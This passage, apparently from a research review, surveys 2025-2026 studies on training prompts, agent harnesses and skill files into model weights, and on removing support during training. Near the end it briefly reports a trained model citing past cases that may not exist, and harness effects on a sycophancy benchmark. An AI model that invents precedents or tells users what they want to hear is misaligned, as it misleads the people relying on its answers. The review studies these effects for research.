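OpenAI used the same model to produce the reasoning and to learn from it. Other groups later used one model to produce the reasoning and trained a different one on it. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier work had not published its policies or data. It supplies policies for eight categories of risk, based on the usage rules of leading AI companies. A request for a deceptive email to steal banking details, for example, falls under privacy. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding.

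The quality of the teacher matters here too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* compared teachers and found that larger ones gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests. The student also learns from any harmful answers that developers don't filter out. The paper also traces unsafe behavior to the base model, the model before this training, which suggests that training on a policy can leave earlier behavior in place.

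### What the loss leaves out

The prompt enters the loss only through the teacher's probabilities, so the reason given for a rule affects training only if it changes those probabilities. Suppose one prompt tells a model to check its work because a wrong dose could hurt a patient, and another because a supervisor rejects unchecked work. If both prompts produce the same probabilities on all the training text, the loss is the same and so is the trained student.

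A reason can still affect the student if it changes what the teacher does somewhere in training. If the supervisor were away in some of the examples, the second teacher might check less often, and the two students would come to differ. Snell and colleagues found something similar when they gave the teacher, but not the student, explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. The more the explanations helped the teacher on a task, the more the student tended to gain from training on it.

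Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of training text matters. They taught a student to perform four tasks in response to code numbers, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number always appeared with one kind of text, the student mostly went by the kind of text. It scored 68 percent with the right number and 61 percent with a wrong one, although a student that used the numbers should have done badly with a wrong one. When every number appeared with every kind of text, the student scored 70 percent with the right number and 16 percent with a wrong one.

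The loss also doesn't record where a behavior came from. In *Flux-OPD* (2026), training averages over several contexts, none of which the student sees. If the teacher checks with probability 0.9 under one prompt and 0.2 under another, and training uses them equally often, the reversed loss is lowest when the student checks with probability 0.6. A single prompt that produced 0.6 would lead to the same result. This example doesn't show whether anyone could recover the prompts from the weights. If developers later change their minds about one of the prompts, they need their own records to know what to retrain.

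## Training a whole agent harness into a model: results and limits

A harness does things that a prompt cannot, such as running tools, blocking actions and sending work back. Developers have usually trained the resulting habits into a model by recording a capable agent at work and fine-tuning another model on its trajectories. When the coding agent described by Luo and colleagues undoes a bad change after a test fails, the record contains a lesson for other projects, but also a lot of code that matters only in the current one.

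Trajectories recorded inside a harness have another drawback. If the harness provides a tool for checking molecules, the trajectories contain calls to that tool, and a student trained on them may keep trying to call it after developers remove it. *Harness-Zero*, from September 2026, is a method for avoiding this mismatch.

### How Harness-Zero works

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to edit spreadsheets, carry out requests across simulated apps, and work out which molecules react to make a given product. They wanted it to work well in a minimal harness, which has a short fixed prompt and a single tool for running commands on a computer.

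An AI agent first built a specialized harness for each kind of task. The agent collected the training tasks that the student had failed, and up to ten other agents studied the failures and suggested changes. The first agent wrote the useful changes into the harness and had the student try the failed tasks again. It went through this cycle three times. Each change had to help with a whole class of tasks, so that the harness could not just store answers. The finished spreadsheet harness had a list of rules, a written workflow and five pieces of code that run at certain moments. One of these compares the edited spreadsheet with the original when the student tries to finish. If the student has overwritten the example cells that show how to fill in the rest, the code makes the student keep working.

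Next, Ye and colleagues turned the harness into private guidance for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted as a reviewer. The reviewer could not open the student's files to compare the spreadsheets itself, so it was instructed to look through the trajectory for signs that the student had compared them. If there were none, the reviewer replaced the student's attempt to finish with a command that made the comparison. The minimal harness then ran the command, and the student saw the result. The student could therefore learn to perform a check that the specialized harness had performed without the student seeing it.

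The reviewer read every response before it took effect and either passed it or replaced it, with at most five replacements per task. Its instructions were to ignore harmless inefficiencies and any mistakes the student would probably notice, and to correct only the next step. This resembles Wood's contingent tutor, who gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The reviewer also had to write each replacement as the student's own train of thought, much like the rewritten trajectories in *EvoIn*.

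Finally, they fine-tuned the student on the corrected trajectories (487 for spreadsheets, 282 for apps and 500 for chemistry) and removed the reviewer, its guidance and the specialized harness.

### What remained without the harness

The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each model completed. For apps, a success means completing a whole group of three related tasks.

| Model and harness | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
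|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialized harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained on one kind of task, minimal harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Trained on all three kinds, minimal harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

The rise from 23.3 to 44.3 percent is much too large to be chance, but the 2.6-point lead over the specialized harness could easily be, since there were only 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 groups of app tasks and 100 chemistry tasks. It is safer to conclude that the trained models did about as well on average as the original model did with its harness. The 44.3 percent is an average over three separate models. The single model trained on everything did better than the untrained model on all three kinds of task but averaged less than the original model did with the specialized harnesses.

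The trained models also took less compute to run, because they did not have to process long instructions at every step. On chemistry, the average input fell from about 118,000 tokens per task to about 15,000.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the trained models behaved as the harness had made the original model behave. They looked for behaviors that the untrained model showed on at least ten test tasks in the specialized harness but not on the same tasks in the minimal one. They found 28, and on those tasks the trained models showed them 82.3 percent of the time on average. The rates varied widely:

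| Behavior | Tasks on which the trained model showed it |
|---|---|
| Inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it | 32 of 32 |
| Leaving the example cells unchanged | 24 of 26 |
| Not repeating a call that has already failed | 22 of 31 |
| Listing at least three possible sets of starting molecules | 59 of 88 |
| Confirming that a change in an app took effect | 6 of 12 |
| Fetching every page of a list, not just the first | 21 of 53 |

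The average probably overstates what training added. Ye and colleagues count the untrained model as 0 percent on these tasks, but they chose the tasks because the model had not shown the behavior in one attempt. It would presumably have shown some of these behaviors by chance on a second attempt. Running the untrained model again would give a fairer baseline.

### Procedure without knowledge

The trained model did worse than the original model in its specialized harness only on chemistry tasks, scoring 30 percent against 38. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model absorbs procedures more easily than specialist knowledge. The spreadsheet and app harnesses consisted mostly of instructions to inspect things, make limited changes and check the result. The chemistry harness also contained a library of known reactions, a tool that used it to suggest starting molecules, and rules of thumb for choosing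 among them.

The behavior counts support this conclusion. The behavior rates averaged about 90 percent on chemistry tasks and 58 percent on app tasks, yet the trained model did worse than the harness on chemistry and better on apps. On chemistry, the trained model had learned most of the routine. It listed possible starting molecules and checked that its answer was well formed, but a well-formed answer can still describe the wrong reaction.

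With 100 test tasks, the 8-point gap could also be due to chance. Or the student may have lacked the working software that the harness supplied along with the facts. An experimenter could test this by putting the reaction library back into the minimal harness without the advice. If the trained student then caught up, it would have been missing the library's contents rather than the habits of using them.

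The training records also differed. The reviewer wrote 94 percent of the text in the chemistry responses, about half in the spreadsheet responses and 13 percent in the app responses. Ye and colleagues do not think this explains the results, but the students did better relative to the harness when they had written more of the text. A model may learn more easily from text close to its own, or the reviewer may simply have had to correct more where the student knew less. Three kinds of task are too few to tell.

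### Good demonstrations can make poor lessons

To find out what made the training work, Ye and colleagues trained the same student separately on six sets of chemistry trajectories. Each set covered the same 500 tasks and included both failed and successful attempts. They then tested every trained student in the minimal harness.

| Source of the trajectories | Success while recording | Student's success afterwards |
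|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| Stronger model, specialized harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student itself, specialized harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student with a reviewer that had no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student with a reviewer that knew the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student with a reviewer guided by the harness | 59.4% | 30% |

The untrained student scored 12 percent, so training it to imitate a stronger model inside the specialized harness made it worse. The trained student kept calling tools it no longer had and often used up all its turns.

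Training on the stronger model's records from the minimal harness did not help either, and missing tools cannot explain why. The reason is probably that a stronger model rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its records do not show how to recover from them. Students trained on such records repeated the same command at least five times in 13 percent of their test attempts on spreadsheets and 21 percent on apps, compared with 0 and 1 percent for students trained with Harness-Zero.

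A reviewer that knew the answers produced almost perfect trajectories, but the student model trained on them barely improved. Ye and colleagues think the reviewer steered the student to each answer through shortcuts that did not work on new molecules. As with the Turkish students who used a chatbot, success during practice did not reliably indicate learning. The same reviewer produced no benefit without the harness's guidance, so its general ability wasn't enough.

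The method needs a capable reviewer, though. When a weaker model reviewed its own chemistry work with the harness's guidance, before any training, it solved 36 percent of the tasks, compared with 48 percent when it ran directly in the specialized harness.

As with context distillation, some of the gain may come from practice rather than from the harness. To test this, Ye and colleagues let the student attempt the training tasks alone, with twice as many attempts as in Harness-Zero, and trained it on its own successes. This raised its score on apps from 26.8 to 50.0 percent, above the untrained model's score with the specialized harness. More than two thirds of the improvement on apps therefore did not require a harness. The same practice did not improve the spreadsheet score and added only two points in chemistry, so the harness's guidance accounts for nearly all of the gain on those tasks.

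### Harnesses that search

In October 2026, Gai and colleagues reported a much less successful attempt to train harnesses into models. Their harnesses called a model many times, kept track of the results and used them to choose what to try next. The researchers wrote out these searches as text and trained a student model the same size as the original to produce the whole search in one go, ending with the answer.

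One task was to write 64 brackets of four types so that every opening bracket had a matching closing one. The model was tiny, with about 680,000 weights. After each proposed step, a checker estimated the chance that the model would complete the sequence correctly, and the harness backed up with probability

1 − (chance after the step ÷ chance before the step)

or a small minimum probability if that was larger. If a step lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the harness backed up with probability 0.75.

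Another task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a grid of 25 squares. Besides the backtracking harness, Gai and colleagues used A\*, a standard search method. A\* always continues from the position with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the distance from the box to the target. From each position, the harness tried only the two moves that the model considered most likely. With this search, it solved almost every puzzle.

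The student models fell far short of these results. Those trained from scratch on the searches did worse than the original model without a harness, while those that started from the original model and also trained on ordinary solutions performed about as well as it did. More searches and longer training made little difference.

The competition mathematics experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. In the largest version of the harness, the model wrote 64 solutions, merged them in groups of four into 16 new ones, merged those into 4, and then merged those into a final answer. This took 85 calls and solved 43.6 percent of the problems, compared with about 31 percent for a single attempt. The best students reached about 36 percent, roughly two fifths of the gain. Students recovered most of the benefit of the smallest versions of the harness, but little of what the larger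 versions added.

### What closed the gap

Gai and colleagues think the students lacked the capacity to carry out the whole search. If so, larger students should do better, and they usually did. On brackets, larger students matched the harness. On Sokoban, they outperformed the backtracking harness, but even the largest student scored 13 points below A\*.

A student model for mathematics with 4 billion weights also beat the harness built around the smaller model. But the larger model was probably better at mathematics before training, so this result doesn't show that it learned to search. Training all of the smaller model's weights made little difference compared with training only a small set of added ones.

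A simpler harness was easier to learn. On brackets, Gai and colleagues tried one that deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake and let the model write them again. A student the same size as the original model learned to signal when to make these deletions. On sequences like those in training, it got 97.0 percent right, compared with 99.6 percent for the harness with a perfect checker and 94.7 percent for the original model alone. When they changed how often each type of bracket appeared, the student scored 68 percent and the harness 87. The student also still needed a small part of the harness, a program to carry out the deletions.

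In arithmetic, writing out more steps closed the gap between the model alone and the model in a harness. Gai and colleagues trained models to simplify expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, and to write out between 0 and 20 of the steps before giving the answer. With few steps, the model did far worse alone than in a harness that checked every step and backed up when necessary. With 19 or 20 steps, enough for nearly all of the calculation, it did as well alone as in the harness.

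Capacity may not be the only problem, because some of the harnesses relied on information that the student no longer had. On Sokoban, one version of the checker searched through possible moves to see whether the puzzle was still solvable. Another estimated the chance of success by having the model complete the puzzle repeatedly. Gai and colleagues used one attempt per estimate when recording searches for the students, but 1,000 when evaluating, so the students learned from much rougher decisions than the harness could make with 1,000 attempts.

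Some searches are also too long to train on. Gai and colleagues tried the merging harness on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model built to write mathematical proofs. Harnesses with five to seven calls did not clearly help. One with 40 calls did, but its record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model could process at once.

### Why a student might be unable to search

Gai and colleagues also proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, some harnesses can do things that a certain kind of student cannot. Their example is deciding whether there is any route from city s to city t, given a table that shows, for every pair of cities, whether a one-way road leads directly from one to the other.

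The proof goes like this:

1. Finding out whether one particular road exists is easy, because it only means looking at one entry in the table. In the proof, this is all the model inside the harness has to do.
2. The harness can then find a route by keeping a list of the cities it has reached. It starts at s, asks which roads lead to new cities, adds those cities to the list and repeats until it finds no more. For N cities it needs at most N² questions, or 10,000 for 100 cities.
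3. The student gets the whole table and has to answer by itself. Under standard assumptions, a language model with a fixed number of layers can do no more in one pass than a type of circuit called TC⁰. Such a circuit also has a fixed number of layers, however large the table is, though each layer can contain many parts that work in parallel and count their inputs.
4. A little written reasoning doesn't help. If the student writes k symbols and each has two possible values, there are 2ᵏ possible texts. If k is only 3 log₂ n, where n is the size of the table, there are n³ texts. A TC⁰ circuit can check that many at the same time with only two extra layers.
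5. Route-finding is as hard as any problem in a class called NL. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve by making lucky guesses with very little memory, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input. Each problem in NL can be turned into a route problem, with the possible states of the computer as cities and its possible steps as roads.
6. A student that could solve every route problem would therefore put all of NL inside TC⁰. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, no such student exists.

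The condition in the last step still appears to be unproved, although AI systems have recently settled many old questions in this field. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviewed the newest results on November 25, and none of them proves or disproves the condition. Five days earlier, Hoza (2026), in *NL = UL*, equated NL with a class in which at most one series of guesses can succeed, but that doesn't establish whether NL fits inside TC⁰.

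Most experts would probably bet that the condition is true, but expert opinion is weaker support than it used to be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how the exponential-time hypothesis, which many other results relied on, was shown to be false in October. If NL did fit inside TC⁰, the proof would no longer rule anything out, but the experimental results would still hold.

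The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers students that write very little, but the Sokoban students wrote out entire searches. It also applies to larger students, as long as their number of layers stays fixed while the tables grow. But in the experiments, the puzzles stayed the same size and larger students usually did better. So the proof shows that combining many easy steps can be much harder than taking any one of them, but not that the small students failed for that reason.

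### Why the two results differ

Harness-Zero's harnesses mostly made the student work more carefully. They prompted it to look at a file before changing it, test its answer, or try something else after a failure, all steps it could already take. Gai and colleagues' harnesses explored many possibilities and kept track of them, and their students had to do all of that in a single output.

The Harness-Zero student also kept much more computing power after training, because it could still run commands, read the results and decide what to do next over many turns. For the route problem, it could write and run a short program that searches the table. The proof doesn't cover a student that can do this. Ye and colleagues accept that their method still needs a harness, though a smaller one.

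The training methods differed too. Gai and colleagues trained their students to imitate recorded searches, which is closer to the chemistry training that failed than to step-by-step correction. The chemistry student learned nothing useful from its own attempts inside the harness, but learned a lot when a reviewer corrected it using the same harness's guidance. Better training might therefore have narrowed the gap in Gai and colleagues' experiments. But their larger students improved with the same kind of training, so model size probably mattered as well. An experiment could test both explanations by correcting a same-size student step by step as it searched, first without tools and then with the ability to run code.

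The evidence so far suggests that training can move working habits into a model's weights, while much of the computation stays outside. For example, a model can learn to request a test before it stops, but software outside the model still has to run the test.

It is also unclear whether these habits would survive in a different harness. Ye and colleagues trained and tested their students in the same minimal harness, so their results are evidence that the students retained the habits, but not that the habits transfer to other harnesses. They cite a 2026 study of coding agents by Le and colleagues, in which changing the harness at test time affected performance more than changing the training method did. In that study, training with feedback from several harnesses did not help the agents in an unfamiliar minimal harness. A developer who puts a trained model into new software therefore cannot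 assume that it will still check its work, or that it will have stopped doing so.

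## Withdrawing support during training: independence, dependence and interference

Harness-Zero removed the reviewer only after training had ended. Other methods remove support while the model is still learning, so that it has to succeed alone and can learn from the result. In 2026 several groups compared agents that always had support, agents that never had it and agents that lost it partway through. Their results suggest that an agent stops needing support mainly because it has practiced without it. The outcome also depends on which support is removed and how well the agent can already do the task.

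### Six skill files, then three, then none

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent had six skill files of written advice. The cleaning file, for example, contained advice to take an object straight to the nearest sink after picking it up. The agent attempted each task eight times, and reinforcement learning made the better attempts more likely.

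Lu and colleagues cut the number of files in stages. With N files and S stages, the limit in stage s is

limit = N × (S − s) ÷ (S − 1), rounded up

For six files and three stages, this gives

- stage 1: 6 × 2 ÷ 2 = 6
- stage 2: 6 × 1 ÷ 2 = 3
- stage 3: 6 × 0 ÷ 2 = 0

Every ten training steps, the researchers tested the agent on practice tasks with and without the files. A file stayed only if the agent did better with it, and if too many files passed, only the most helpful ones stayed. The agent spent the last third of its training without any files.

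The 3-billion-weight model then completed 87.9 percent of the test tasks without skill files. AgentOCR, a similar method that never uses them, reached 78.2 percent. On a simulated shopping site the figures were 66.4 and 56.3 percent. Lu and colleagues also tried other schedules on ALFWorld:

| Files allowed in each stage | Tested with files | Tested without files |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% |
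| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| 0, 0, 0 | | 78.9% |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Files kept at random, not by helpfulness | 76.6% | 62.9% |

With the files present, the first two agents performed about equally well. Without them, the agent that had trained with all six throughout did worse than the one that had trained with none. Its losses also varied widely by task. Its success rate fell from 95.2 to 25.8 percent on heating tasks and from 74.1 to 36.7 percent on cooling tasks, but rose slightly on cleaning tasks. The same training can therefore leave an agent dependent on support for one kind of task but not for another.

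The last two rows complicate the case for fading. Lu and colleagues' analysis implies that smaller changes make training more stable, so four small cuts should have disrupted it less than two large ones. But the five-stage agent did badly both with and without files, so it seems to have learned less overall rather than become dependent on them. Random selection left a gap of 13.7 points even though the schedule ended without files. Some practice without files is evidently not enough if the agent loses the wrong files first, although differences between training runs could explain part of both results.

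Early in training, the files barely helped because the model hadn't yet learned to follow them. Then they helped more, and later less. Leont'ev's parallelogram has the same shape, but he compared age groups, whereas this pattern comes from one learner followed over time. Part of the later decline comes from the method, however, because Lu and colleagues tested the model only with the files they had not yet removed.

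### Measuring the gap while it closes

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, object that a preset timetable removes skills regardless of what the agent has learned. In their method, the agent attempts the same task both with and without its skill. The difference in success on practice tasks, smoothed over several tests, determines how often the agent gets the skill:

share of attempts with the skill = 0.1 + 0.8 × tanh(gap ÷ 0.2)

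Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and a negative gap counts as zero. If the skill adds 30 percentage points, the agent has it in 82 percent of attempts. This falls to 47 percent if the skill adds 10 points, and to 10 percent if it adds none. Once the smoothed gap is negative, Lin and colleagues retire the skill permanently.

Lin and colleagues also changed how training assigns credit. Suppose all four attempts with a skill succeed but only one of four without it does. The average over all eight is 0.625, so the one unaided success is 0.375 above average. The four unaided attempts alone average 0.25, and the same success is 0.75 above that. They add this second comparison to the usual one, so that unaided successes have more influence on the model.

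On ALFWorld, a model with 7 billion weights reached 90.6 percent success without skills, compared with 85.9 percent for SKILL0. The timing of retirement explains little of this difference. Success fell by only 1.1 points when Lin and colleagues never retired skills, but by 3.3 points when they stopped pairing aided and unaided attempts. Their ALFWorld runs also had a preset limit of six skills, then three, then none, so measurement alone did not determine when skills were retired.

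The method scored 88.5 percent on the simplest chore, moving one object, while SKILL0 scored 100. The agent was already good at this chore, so the gap was small and hard to measure, and Lin and colleagues think such a weak signal can lead to retiring a skill too early. Skills also weren't necessary for a high score, since GiGPO, a training algorithm that uses no skill files, reached 90.8 percent in the same comparison.

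### Learning to ask for a skill that isn't there

In those experiments, the researchers decided when the agent had a skill. Many agents instead load skills themselves, and training can change how often they do. *SkillCore* offers the cleanest comparison because it trained two versions of a model on the same records of real agents at work, edited differently for each. The first version's records kept the steps in which the agent loaded a general-purpose skill, such as a debugging procedure. For the second version, an AI model deleted those steps and the skill's text but left the work that followed.

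The researchers then ran two tests. In the first, they gave the model 348 unfinished tasks, each stopped just before the original agent loaded a general skill. The model did not get that skill, and an AI judge scored what it did. In the second, they used 228 tasks that required a skill containing information the model could not get otherwise, such as how to use a private system. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion weights.

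| Training | Tried to load the missing general skill | Loaded a skill when it needed one | Gain in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.0% | |
| Loading steps kept | 44.5% | | 16.4% |
| Loading steps deleted | 2.6% | 13.2% | 54.4% |
| Mixture | 19.5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |

Keeping the loading steps in the training records taught the model to load skills, and deleting them taught it not to, even when it had no other way to get the information. Training on the edited records plus a quarter as many records in which agents loaded specialized skills restored the needed calls, but the model also started trying to load general skills again. Matusov's objection to judging children by what they do on their own applies to agents too, since a capable agent also has to know when to ask for help.

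The abstract attributes the 54.4 percent gain to SkillCore, but in the results table it comes from the run with deletions only. The recommended mixture gained 42.8 percent. For a model with 72 billion weights, the abstract's figure of 24.8 percent also comes from a run with deletions only, on twice as much data, while the mixture gained 7.3 percent.

A model may try to use an aid without needing it, much as a person may glance at a recipe she knows by heart. The model trained on the mixture tried to load general skills slightly more often than the untrained model did, but it performed much better than the untrained model when working without them.

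It is less certain that the model absorbed the skills themselves. The deletion-only model improved about as much on tasks involving 120 skills absent from its training data, so it probably learned a general way of working. The judge also saw at most three turns of work. A model that used one of them trying to load a missing skill had fewer left for useful work, which may account for some of the difference between the first two kinds of training. Each result comes from a single training run.

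### Which tasks need help

In *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own skills. It first tries a task four times without help, then drafts four skills based on those attempts. The method checks whether each draft would have made the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. The agent gets the best draft for four more attempts only if the draft's estimated benefit is positive.

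On ALFWorld tasks where the agent had failed every attempt in the first set, success rose by 21.1 points in the second set. It rose by 5.4 points where the agent had sometimes succeeded and fell by 2.3 points where it had always succeeded. This looks like the expertise reversal effect, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern. An agent that fails four times in a row may succeed on the fifth attempt without help, and one that succeeds all four times cannot improve its score. The agent also rarely received a skill on tasks where it had always succeeded, so skills can explain little of the drop there.

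A pilot study by Zhong and colleagues is better evidence of a reversal. They measured the agent's ability in separate attempts, then compared its success with and without each skill. On average, skills helped on tasks the agent could solve in a minority of attempts and hurt on tasks it could solve in most or all of them. Withholding unhelpful skills also mattered in training. The full method reached 94.8 percent on ALFWorld. When the agent always received its best skill draft, even one with no estimated benefit, it reached 85.8 percent, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning without skills (85.6 percent).

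Zhong and colleagues also picked training tasks on which skills had helped early on, and later tested the agent on them without skills. Success had risen by these amounts:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 19.7 | 0.0 to 39.5 |
| ALFWorld (chores) | 29.6 | 20.4 to 38.9 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 65.0 | 56.0 to 73.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 16.6 | 10.7 to 22.5 |

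These tests have the same weakness as Vygotsky and Luria's finding that children's unaided memory doubled or tripled after practice with aids. The agent kept training between tests, so it might have improved without ever using a skill. A better comparison is with a model that learned to write skills but never used them on tasks. It scored 90.3 percent on ALFWorld, 4.5 points below the full method. Using the skills therefore seems to have produced a gain that lasted after they were removed, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

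### A teacher that revises its help

Hard tasks benefit most from help partly because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. It compares attempts at the same task, so if all of them fail or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, calculate how often a group is useful. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

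1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 8 percent when p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is 0.01, and 94 percent when p is 0.3. A hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.3 therefore makes the model about 12 times as likely to learn something from the task. If the hint makes every attempt succeed, the model learns nothing from it.

In AutoScaffold, a stronger model acts as a teacher. Every ten training steps, it studies the student's attempts, works out why the student is failing at each type of task, and writes or revises advice. At step 40 of one run, for example, the student kept reheating an object that it had already put in the right place, so the teacher told it to place the object once and stop. The teacher then compares how well the student does with the new advice, the old advice and no advice. It can show the advice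 for at most half of the groups of attempts.

The table shows how often a student with 1.5 billion weights succeeded on ALFWorld without advice, after different kinds of training.

| Advice during training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Revised, shown at most half the time | 93.9% |
| Revised, always shown | 86.0% |
| Revised, but never tested before use | 79.8% |
| SKILL0's skill files, never revised | 78.6% |

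Always showing the advice removed the entire benefit, which agrees with the SKILL0 result. But support did not have to fade steadily. In one run, the teacher gave more advice at first, then almost none, then more again for tasks with two objects. In mathematics, where the hints were the openings of solutions, the average share of the solution shown rose from 28.7 to 33.7 percent and ended at 26.7 percent. Regular practice without support may therefore matter more than a smooth withdrawal.

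Zhang and colleagues cite Wood, Bruner and Ross for the principle of adjusting help to the learner, although a large replication found no advantage in tutoring three-year-olds this way. AutoScaffold doesn't settle whether the principle is right, even for models. Students starting from the same points in training learned more over the next 20 steps with revised advice than with the previous advice or none, but the revised advice might simply have been better written. Researchers could test this by giving one student the advice that the teacher wrote for another student at the same stage. If it worked equally well, matching the advice to the individual student would not explain the gain.

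### When the harness comes back

Restoring a support might be useless or even harmful once a model has learned to do without it. *Training with Harnesses* tested this after on-policy harness self-distillation. This method works like on-policy context distillation, except that the teacher gets a harness's intermediate results instead of a fixed prompt.

One of the harnesses helped a model choose a criminal charge or identify a type of chemical reaction. It looked up similar past cases and had the model draft an answer. It then found five cases that supported the draft and five that opposed it, and the model made its decision. The table gives accuracy for reactions and the F1 score for charges, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added charges.

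| | Criminal charges | Chemical reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Original model in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Trained model alone | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Trained model in the harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

Putting back a planning harness made almost no difference on competition mathematics (69.1 percent against 69.5). The loss on legal charges was also small, but the loss on reactions was substantial, at 7.2 points. The researchers attribute the losses to interference. In one legal case they examined, the trained model weighed several charges by itself, but the retrieved cases clustered around charges that were obvious but wrong.

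This resembles the Shakespeare experts who did worse with notes. But the harness might hinder any model that is good enough, whether or not it learned from the harness. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a harness produced a model that scored 90.0 percent on reactions, but nobody tested that model with the harness. If it also lost about seven points, the cause would be unreliable retrieved cases, not a conflict with something the model had absorbed.

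The model's habit of citing past cases is stronger evidence that some of its behavior came from the harness. Near the end of training, it supported its answer with a specific past case in 97.5 percent of a sample of legal answers and 90 percent of chemical ones, although its prompt contained no cases. Models trained on the same tasks in other ways did this less than 10 percent of the time. The abacus users' errors of exactly five are similar evidence that a skill was learned with a particular tool. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the form of the harness's reasoning but not its library of cases. In legal work that would be a serious fault, since the precedents might not exist.

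### Skills tied to one harness

Removing a model's harness almost always means putting the model into another one, even if the new one is minimal. If the score then drops, the model may have depended on the old harness, or it may just be unable to operate the new one.

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated these possibilities. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on successful trajectories from a larger one. Training in a single harness improved performance there, but in some cases reduced it almost to zero in another harness. To teach only the use of a harness, they wrote instructions that spelled out every operation, so that the model merely had to carry them out. On a benchmark of tool use over several turns, the results in the target harness were:

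| Training | Success in the target harness |
|---|---|
| Solved tasks from other harnesses | 8.5% |
| Practice at operating the target harness | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

The model could evidently learn to solve tasks in one harness and use that knowledge in another, but only if it also knew how to operate the second. The same problem may affect SKILL0's comparison, because the agent that always had six files had never acted on a prompt without them. Training that agent briefly without the files would help to test this. If it recovered much faster than a new agent learned, it had probably kept the knowledge and did worse at first because the prompt was unfamiliar.

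In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning did much less damage than distillation, and training in one harness did not substantially harm performance in others. This does not mean that the benefits of reinforcement learning carry over to other harnesses. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on trajectories from four coding harnesses. Depending on how they compared rewards, success in those harnesses rose by 0.48 or 0.77 points. In a fifth, unfamiliar harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment is a weak test of transfer because the gains in the familiar harnesses were so small.

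The harness itself made a much larger difference, with average success ranging from 2.1 percent in one harness to 9.3 percent in another. Changing the harness also had a far larger effect than training on how often the agent searched, edited and tested. Much of what looks like an agent's own way of working may therefore come from the software around it.

Other studies found partial transfer. In *SKT* (2026), models trained to use skill files in one harness improved in another, although training in the second harness helped more. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that behavior learned in variants of a harness can persist in the original one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trains its model in many small harnesses to avoid tying the model's strategies to a single harness.

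### How far the human comparison goes

AI agents most clearly resemble human learners in needing practice without the aid. Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did well until they took the exam without it, and SKILL0's agent did well until it lost its six files. SKILLC's unaided attempts and AutoScaffold's limit of one half roughly correspond to practicing recall, which benefits human learners.

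Students gained about as much from educational software that kept its support constant as from software that changed it, but SKILL0's agent did worse when trained with constant support than with none. One likely reason for the difference is that students also work without the software, in class or at home, while the agent never attempted a training task without its files.

"Dependence" can also mean different things. People set too many reminders partly because they underestimate their memory, and showing them their real scores reduces the excess. SkillCore's model tried to load missing skills because its training records contained skill-loading steps. Deleting those steps was enough to stop it, so we need not assume that the model doubted its ability.

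None of the agent experiments here resembles the forbidden-toy experiments, in which children gave up something they wanted in order to keep a rule. Following a skill file usually helped the agent earn its reward. The agent experiments therefore test what an agent can do without support, and provide almost no evidence about whether it would keep a rule when doing so meant giving something up.

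## Finding and removing behavior after it has been trained in

The argument about coherence assumes that behavior is harder to see and remove when it is in a model's weights than when it is in a text or a program. The evidence mostly supports this for removal. It is more mixed for seeing, because people can read every line of a harness and still fail to predict how it will affect a particular model.

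### A readable harness with unpredictable effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three harnesses. One harness, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse in this harness than when tested directly, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Both models had the same harness and questions, so nobody could have predicted these opposite effects from the harness alone.

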